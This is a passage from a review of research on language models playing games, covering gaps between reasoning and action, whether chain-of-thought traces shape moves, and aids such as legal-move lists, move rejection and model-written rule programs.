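In most of these failures, the model kept pressing familiar buttons after calculating that it should try a new one. The greedy action can differ from the optimal one only while at least one button is untried, because untried buttons have the highest score. These failures are strong evidence of a gap between reasoning and action, but mainly for decisions about exploring.

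Written reasoning still helped the Gemma2 models explore. With ten buttons and no reasoning, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons in 50 turns. With a CoT prompt, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%, and the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%.

Schmied and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning, acted, and became more likely to repeat what earned a reward. This improved the two smaller models' choices. When the smallest model trained without written reasoning, it barely matched its results with a CoT prompt and no training. But when the researchers trained on a UCB program's choices instead, the results were about equally good with and without reasoning. Reasoning may therefore have helped mainly by leading the model to try better actions during training.

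The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it reports the gap only for the 27B model before training. The results show that the smaller models chose better after training, but not that their choices matched their reasoning more often.

The smallest model also improved in tic-tac-toe, where a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When the prompt listed the legal moves, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random player and from −0.95 to 0 against MCTS. The comparison with and without reasoning covered only bandits, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed in tic-tac-toe.

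### GPT-4's errors, checked by hand

Duan and colleagues read 157 turns that GPT-4 played with a CoT prompt against conventional game programs such as MCTS. They sorted GPT-4's mistakes into five types.

| Mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| The move did not fit a reasonable plan | 45.1% |
| The model missed an immediate win or loss | 33.3% |
| The model overlooked a risk while pursuing a bigger reward | 15.7% |
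| The model misread the position | 9.8% |
| The model made an arithmetic error | 9.8% |

The shares add up to about 114%, so some mistakes must belong to more than one type. All five shares are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a sample of 51 mistakes. If so, the standard error of the largest share is about 7 percentage points.

In one game of Breakthrough, GPT-4 gave a sensible plan to fend off a frontal attack but moved pieces at the back that could not do so. It may have failed to act on its plan. But it may also have misidentified those pieces as able to help, in which case the move did follow from its reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the bandit result because a general plan does not specify a move, whereas a UCB calculation does.

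The missed wins and losses are also ambiguous, because a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether GPT-4 failed to detect a winning move or detected it without writing it down.

### Scoring the steps

Lin and colleagues used programs to check the reasoning. Their game-specific prompts split each decision into two or three sub-questions with definite answers. In Surround, a game similar to Snake, one sub-question is which directions are open. The model writes its answers in a fixed format, and a program scores them from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.52 across eight games, the highest of 17 models. Its scores ranged from 0.92 in Pong to 0.18 in Connect Four.

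Models with better answers usually had better results, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two averages across the 17 models. A stronger model is likely to do better on both, so this doesn't show that the answers caused the results.

In poker, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet aggressively because of that mistake, and lost all its chips. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged their chances of winning competently, but often folded when they could have stayed in without betting more chips, even though the prompt warned against this.

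In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest for its answers (0.97), but its game result was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. It predicted the ball's position correctly but tried to centre the paddle on it, ignoring an instruction to use the paddle's corner. Because the game skips frames, the paddle could not always stop in the right place, and sometimes moved back and forth and missed the ball.

### False descriptions before optimal moves

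Programs can also check ordinary reasoning text. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a method for chess in which a language model extracts every piece and move mentioned in a trace, and a chess engine checks whether they are correct. This measures the text's accuracy, but not whether its errors affected the chosen move.

A model can misdescribe the board and still choose a move rated optimal. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from the tic-tac-toe traces of a model trained with reinforcement learning. In one, the board had one O and six empty squares, but the model described two Os and one empty square. In the other, the model miscounted the pieces and wrote a plan to force a win. The paper rates both moves as optimal and suggests that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching from an accurate picture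 of the board.

However, these two moves are weak evidence of skill. In the first position, four of the six legal moves lead to a draw with best play, so a random player would usually choose an optimal one. In the second, only two squares are empty and the opponent can win on either, so both legal moves lose and count as optimal. The examples show that the descriptions were wrong, but not that the model had another way of finding good moves.

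### Deleting parts of a trace

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether the written reasoning affects the move. They used four-in-a-row, played on a 4x9 board where a player may take any empty square. They deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces and had each model choose again using what remained.

| Deleted text | Turns in which the move changed, by model |
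|---|---|
| The conclusion | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The conclusion and all analysis of the most-analysed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The conclusion and the deeper lookahead for the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The written reasoning about the chosen move clearly influenced the decision, while the deeper lookahead had almost no effect. A separate analysis of more models supports this. A formula that valued only the position right after each candidate move predicted the models' choices better than one that used all the lookahead they had written.

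Depending on the model, the move stayed the same in 40% to 68% of turns even when the reasoning included no analysis of it. The reasoning still began with a scan of the board for threats, which may have been enough to suggest the move. The experiment also does not separate the effect of evaluating a move from the effect of naming it, because the paragraphs that influenced the choice did both.

### Cutting a trace short

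*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured how a model's choice changed as it reasoned. The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

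A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, played 50 games against each of five simple programs. The researchers cut off its reasoning trace after each sentence and asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and which action it would take. The table shows the average probability of the best action.

| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
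| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Copies the model's last action (tit-for-tat) | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model typically settled on its choice only 98% of the way through the trace, so it was not simply justifying a decision made at the start. The "before" figures may understate how well direct queries can work, because the researchers forced a model trained to reason to answer without reasoning.

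Much of the improvement may come from a general shift towards defection. Defecting is the best reply to the first three opponents, and to the fourth once it has started to defect. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation is best, but the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.29 to 0.65.

In games against tit-for-tat, the model also sometimes reasoned wrongly and chose its move accordingly. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the trace. In one round, it was almost certain of the right answer, but it abandoned that answer after reconsidering an old defection and became more likely to defect. Not every such change was a reasoning error, because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after a run of mutual defections tit-for-tat looks the same as a player that always defects.

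### Knowledge that stays inside the model

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes more likely in its output. In 73.9% of rounds, words such as "exploit" ranked in the top 20 somewhere in the trace but never appeared in the text. This suggests that the trace leaves out some of what the model represents internally. But a word has many chances to reach the top 20 in a long trace, and the researchers did not test whether removing the concept would change the model's choice.

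Huang and colleagues used planning questions from ACPBench-Hard to look for unexpressed knowledge in Qwen3.5 models. They gave the models possible answers and asked whether each was valid. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict validity from the models' hidden states, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' judgements. On questions about the effects of an action, the probe reached 88%.

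In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. Huang and colleagues call these "externalization failures", meaning that the model had the information but did not express it. But if the probe's errors were independent of the model's, this would happen in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases, so the 32% adds little to the two accuracy figures. The probe was also trained on correct answers, so it may use the hidden states in a way the model does not.

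A later test gave a model a full list of what could become true or possible in each problem. The list corrected 12.2% of the errors where the probe had been right and 14.3% of those where the probe had also been wrong. That difference is well within chance, so the probe did not predict which errors the list would fix.

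## Legal-move lists, checkers and code in place of reasoning

A model that reasons before it moves still has to work out which moves are legal, and an ordinary program can do that for it. The program can list the legal moves in the prompt, or reject an illegal move and ask the model for another. If nobody has written such a program for the game, a model can write one from the rules. Once the program has removed illegal moves, the remaining losses show how weak the model's strategy is.

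### Adding the list to the prompt

In chess, a list of legal moves helps models choose legal moves far more than a CoT prompt does. The table averages the results of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning.

| Prompt | Legal moves | Top-three moves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query, no list | 68.7% | 18.8% |
| CoT prompt, no list | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| Direct query, list | 93.5% | 20.4% |
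| CoT prompt, list | 95.1% | 25.9% |

The legal-move list raised the share of legal moves by 25 to 28 percentage points, while the CoT prompt changed it by less than 2 points in either direction. Strong moves became clearly more common only when the models had both the list and the CoT prompt.

Most of the additional legal moves the model chose when given the list were weak. With a CoT prompt, the list led to 28 more legal moves per 100 positions but fewer than 6 more top-three moves, or about one in five. A random player picks a top-three move about one time in seven. The one-in-five figure is only a rough guide, because the list may also have changed moves that were already legal.

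As in the ten-game test, some models still broke the rules when given a list of legal moves. Qwen3 failed to name a legal move in 4.1% of positions with a direct query and 10.2% with a CoT prompt. The models that made illegal moves in *SPIN-Bench* also had a full list.

In full games, the legal-move list raised ratings less than reasoning did. With a CoT prompt, adding the list raised GPT-4.1's rating from 1623 to 1686 and DeepSeek-V3's from 1482 to 1553, and both gains are within the uncertainty of the ratings. When the models had the list, the CoT prompt raised their ratings by 103 and 171 points, respectively. ChessArena allows retries, which make an illegal first answer less harmful.

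Kolasani and colleagues varied the information they gave two reasoning models in games against a random player. The scores are on the same 100-point scale as before.

| Information | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Board and list on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board on request, list always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Board and list always shown | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Position in one-line code on request, list on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
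| Position in one-line code on request, no list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of removing the list. The ordinary board diagram omits castling rights, so the researchers switched to the one-line code when they removed the list. Grok lost 26.6 points without the list. o4-mini lost 8.3, which could be due to chance. The paper's main text instead compares o4-mini's result with the first row and suggests that some models may do better without a list, but its appendix makes the correct comparison.

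o4-mini gained 20 points when the list was always visible, although it had not been losing games through invalid replies. The gain must therefore have come from better play. Kolasani and colleagues suggest that models have trouble requesting the information they need, and a prompt that already contains it removes that task.

A list of legal moves can also help during training. When Schmied and colleagues left the list out of their tic-tac-toe training, the small Gemma2 model finished with an average score of 0.45 instead of 0.75. With the list, the model did not have to learn by trial and error which moves were invalid.

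A note on a York University website, *ChessBench* (2026), reports that a list had a much larger effect, raising Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This figure is not usable as evidence. No traceable experiment supports it, and the note cites only the ranking pages of a chess-testing site, also called ChessBench, and gives no model version, prompt or number of positions. The blogger who published it, jonathan (2026), states in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the text. The figure is also far from ChessArena's results for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share rose from 68.4% to 99.6% with a CoT prompt.

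### Rejecting a move and asking again

A harness can instead withhold the list from the model, reject an illegal move and prompt the model for another. Unlike Goedendag's validation agent, a program that applies the rules correctly never approves an illegal move, but the model still has to find a legal one.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested how models respond to a rejection in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The eight models were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan added a failed move and the referee's message to the transcript and measured the change in the move's probability:

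G = log P(move before the failure record) − log P(move after it)

G is positive when the feedback makes the model less likely to repeat the failed move. It averaged −1.38 per token, so each token of the failed move became about four times as likely. The table shows how often the failed move was the model's most likely answer.

| Failed move | Before the record | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, illegal | 7% | 20% |
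| Connect Four, legal but losing | 16% | 22% |
| Othello, illegal | 1% | 18% |
| Sokoban, illegal | 18% | 35% |
| Sokoban, legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable | 38% | 19% |

After a message that a move had failed, four of the eight models clearly became more likely to repeat it, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to. The models seem to have copied the move because it was in the transcript, since a neutral reply, "Move received.", raised the move's probability almost as much as the failure message did.

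However, the models would rarely have chosen most of these failed moves, because Gumaan had made them by altering correct moves or picking failing moves at random. When the model itself ranked the failed move highly, the share of repeats fell from 66% to 32%. This case is closer to real play, so feedback probably helps there, though many repeats remain.

Gumaan also changed the feedback for three of the smallest models, again mostly with altered moves. The table compares each version with the standard record, which contains the move and a message explaining why it failed.

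| Change to the record | Typical change in the failed move's probability |
|---|---|
| Replace the move with a description of the failure | × 0.44 |
| Replace the move with a bare failure marker | × 0.49 |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed moves | × 1.03 |
| Quote the move in the message as well | × 2.2 |
| Record the same failure twice | × 5.4 |

These differences mostly disappeared when two of the models played freely. With the standard record, 72% of their failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 71% with the added instruction and 75% with the description. The share rose to 94% when the harness deleted the failed attempt and prompted the model again, because a model that always gives its most likely answer tends to answer the same prompt the same way.

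Blocking the models from writing a failed move again cut exact repeats to 3% or less. But the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models replaced one illegal move with another. Their main problem was finding a legal move, and listing the legal moves would have addressed that directly.

Larger models may make better use of feedback. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compared two ways of giving models more chances at chess puzzles. One was "modulo-style" prompting, named after a method in which an outside checker criticises an answer and the model tries again. The other counted a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts was right. General models did better with modulo-style prompting, while models trained on chess gained more from the ten attempts.

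### Turning the rules into a program

Lists and rejections both need a program that knows the rules. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one, which they call a code world model. The process has four steps:

1. The system plays five games with random moves and records the states, legal moves, observations and rewards.
2. Gemini reads the rules and these records and writes a set of Python functions. One lists the legal moves in a state, and another returns the state that follows a move. Others give the rewards, detect the end of the game and specify what each player can see.
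3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with every recorded move. The share of tests it passes is its transition accuracy.
4. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error report and revises the program. The system keeps several versions and favours those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to Gemini.

In tic-tac-toe, the legal-move function only has to return the empty squares. Once the program is ready, MCTS chooses the moves without Gemini.

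For each move, MCTS runs 1,000 simulations inside the program. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows moves that have scored well or rarely been tried, much like the UCB rule for bandits. When it reaches a new state, it estimates the state's value either by playing ten random games to the end or by using a scoring function that Gemini wrote. It then updates the averages for the moves it followed. In games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that generates a possible full history consistent with what the player has seen, and each simulation starts from one of these histories.

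### Results against the same model

The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves with its trained reasoning on. It had the same rules and sample games but no list of legal moves, and it forfeited if it failed to give a valid move. Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten games for the study. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches per game.

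| Game | Program's wins | Wins by forfeit | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 6x6 board (new) | 182 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Chess variant on a 5x5 board (new) | 200 | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 16 | 26 | 8 |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 68 | 16 | 118 | 14 |

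Gemini struggled to make legal moves in backgammon and the chess variant, where forfeits decided 389 of the 400 matches. In Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe, it almost always played legally but was outplayed. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found the same in Connect Four with a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. It made no illegal moves in 30 games but lost 29 of them to MCTS using a program the model had written.

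These matches test the program and the search together. Lehrach and colleagues did not test Gemini with only the program's list of legal moves, so it is unclear how well Gemini would have played the chess variant without the forfeits.

Some of the programs were also faulty. After 500 calls, the one for gin rummy passed only 78% of its tests. It beat Gemini because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the matches, but it forfeited 94% of its matches against an MCTS player that used the correct rules. In Hand of war, the program predicted about 98% of moves correctly in a separate test, yet it lost more often than it won even against a random player.

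The backgammon result is more surprising, because the program was 99.93% accurate on new games but lost 185 of 200 matches against MCTS with the true rules. The paper does not explain these losses, which contradict its claim that the two are similarly good in every game without hidden information.

### When a tested program still loses

A small error can matter if it affects the positions that decide games. Aguilar Martín tested this by adding a rule to the 5x5 chess variant. If neither side has captured the enemy general after 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half the games between MCTS players.

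If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the probability that N sample games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.0253, five games would miss this rule 88% of the time and 40 games would miss it 36% of the time. A program without the rule could then pass every test. The expected harm is

harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

where c is the drop in win rate caused by the missing rule.

To measure c, Aguilar Martín matched MCTS using a hand-written program that lacked the new rule against MCTS using the correct program. The side without the rule scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules, with 2,400 games in each condition. GPT-5.4 mini also wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the new one. The nine that passed every test scored 34.5%. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

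The failure therefore came from an incomplete rulebook, not from a model misreading the rules. In small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found almost no hidden errors, and a program for tic-tac-toe was correct in all 5,478 reachable states. More sample games did not fix the problem, because the models translated the rules they were given and did not infer the missing rule from the examples.

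Testing a program on skilled play can expose errors that random games miss. In Beacon, a small game with hidden information, a deliberately faulty program passed 8,156 checks and lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player revealed the fault.

### Costs and smaller models

A list of legal moves adds the least computation of these aids, since it only makes each prompt slightly longer. A model that writes code does most of its work before the first game. Lehrach and colleagues needed an average of 2 calls to Gemini for Connect Four, 5.2 for the chess variant, 16.8 for backgammon and 144 for Hand of war. After that, playing required no further calls. A model that chooses its own moves must be called at least once per turn, and with a CoT prompt it has to write new reasoning each time.

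Neither study compared the price of a CoT prompt with that of code in the same game. Aguilar Martín paid about $0.135 for 30 games of Connect Four, including the program and the opponent's moves. Direct queries cost $0.001 to $0.005 per game, so in this case code's advantage was stronger play rather than lower cost. MCTS also needs processor time, which was the main bottleneck.

Writing the program can be too hard for a small model. GPT-5 nano failed all five attempts at the original 5x5 chess variant, while GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in four of five. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write such programs without repeated repairs. They trained it first on reference programs for 30 games, then with rewards from automatic checks.

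One check runs 100 random games to look for crashes and contradictions, such as an unfinished game with no legal moves. Another uses about five short scenarios per game, which a stronger model writes from the rules. The scenarios test cases such as draw limits and illegal moves. They can cover rules that random games seldom reach, but they are unlikely to reveal a rule missing from the text the model was given.

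Learning from reference programs made the model's code valid more often, and the practice stage made it follow the rules more closely. Games with hidden information remained difficult.
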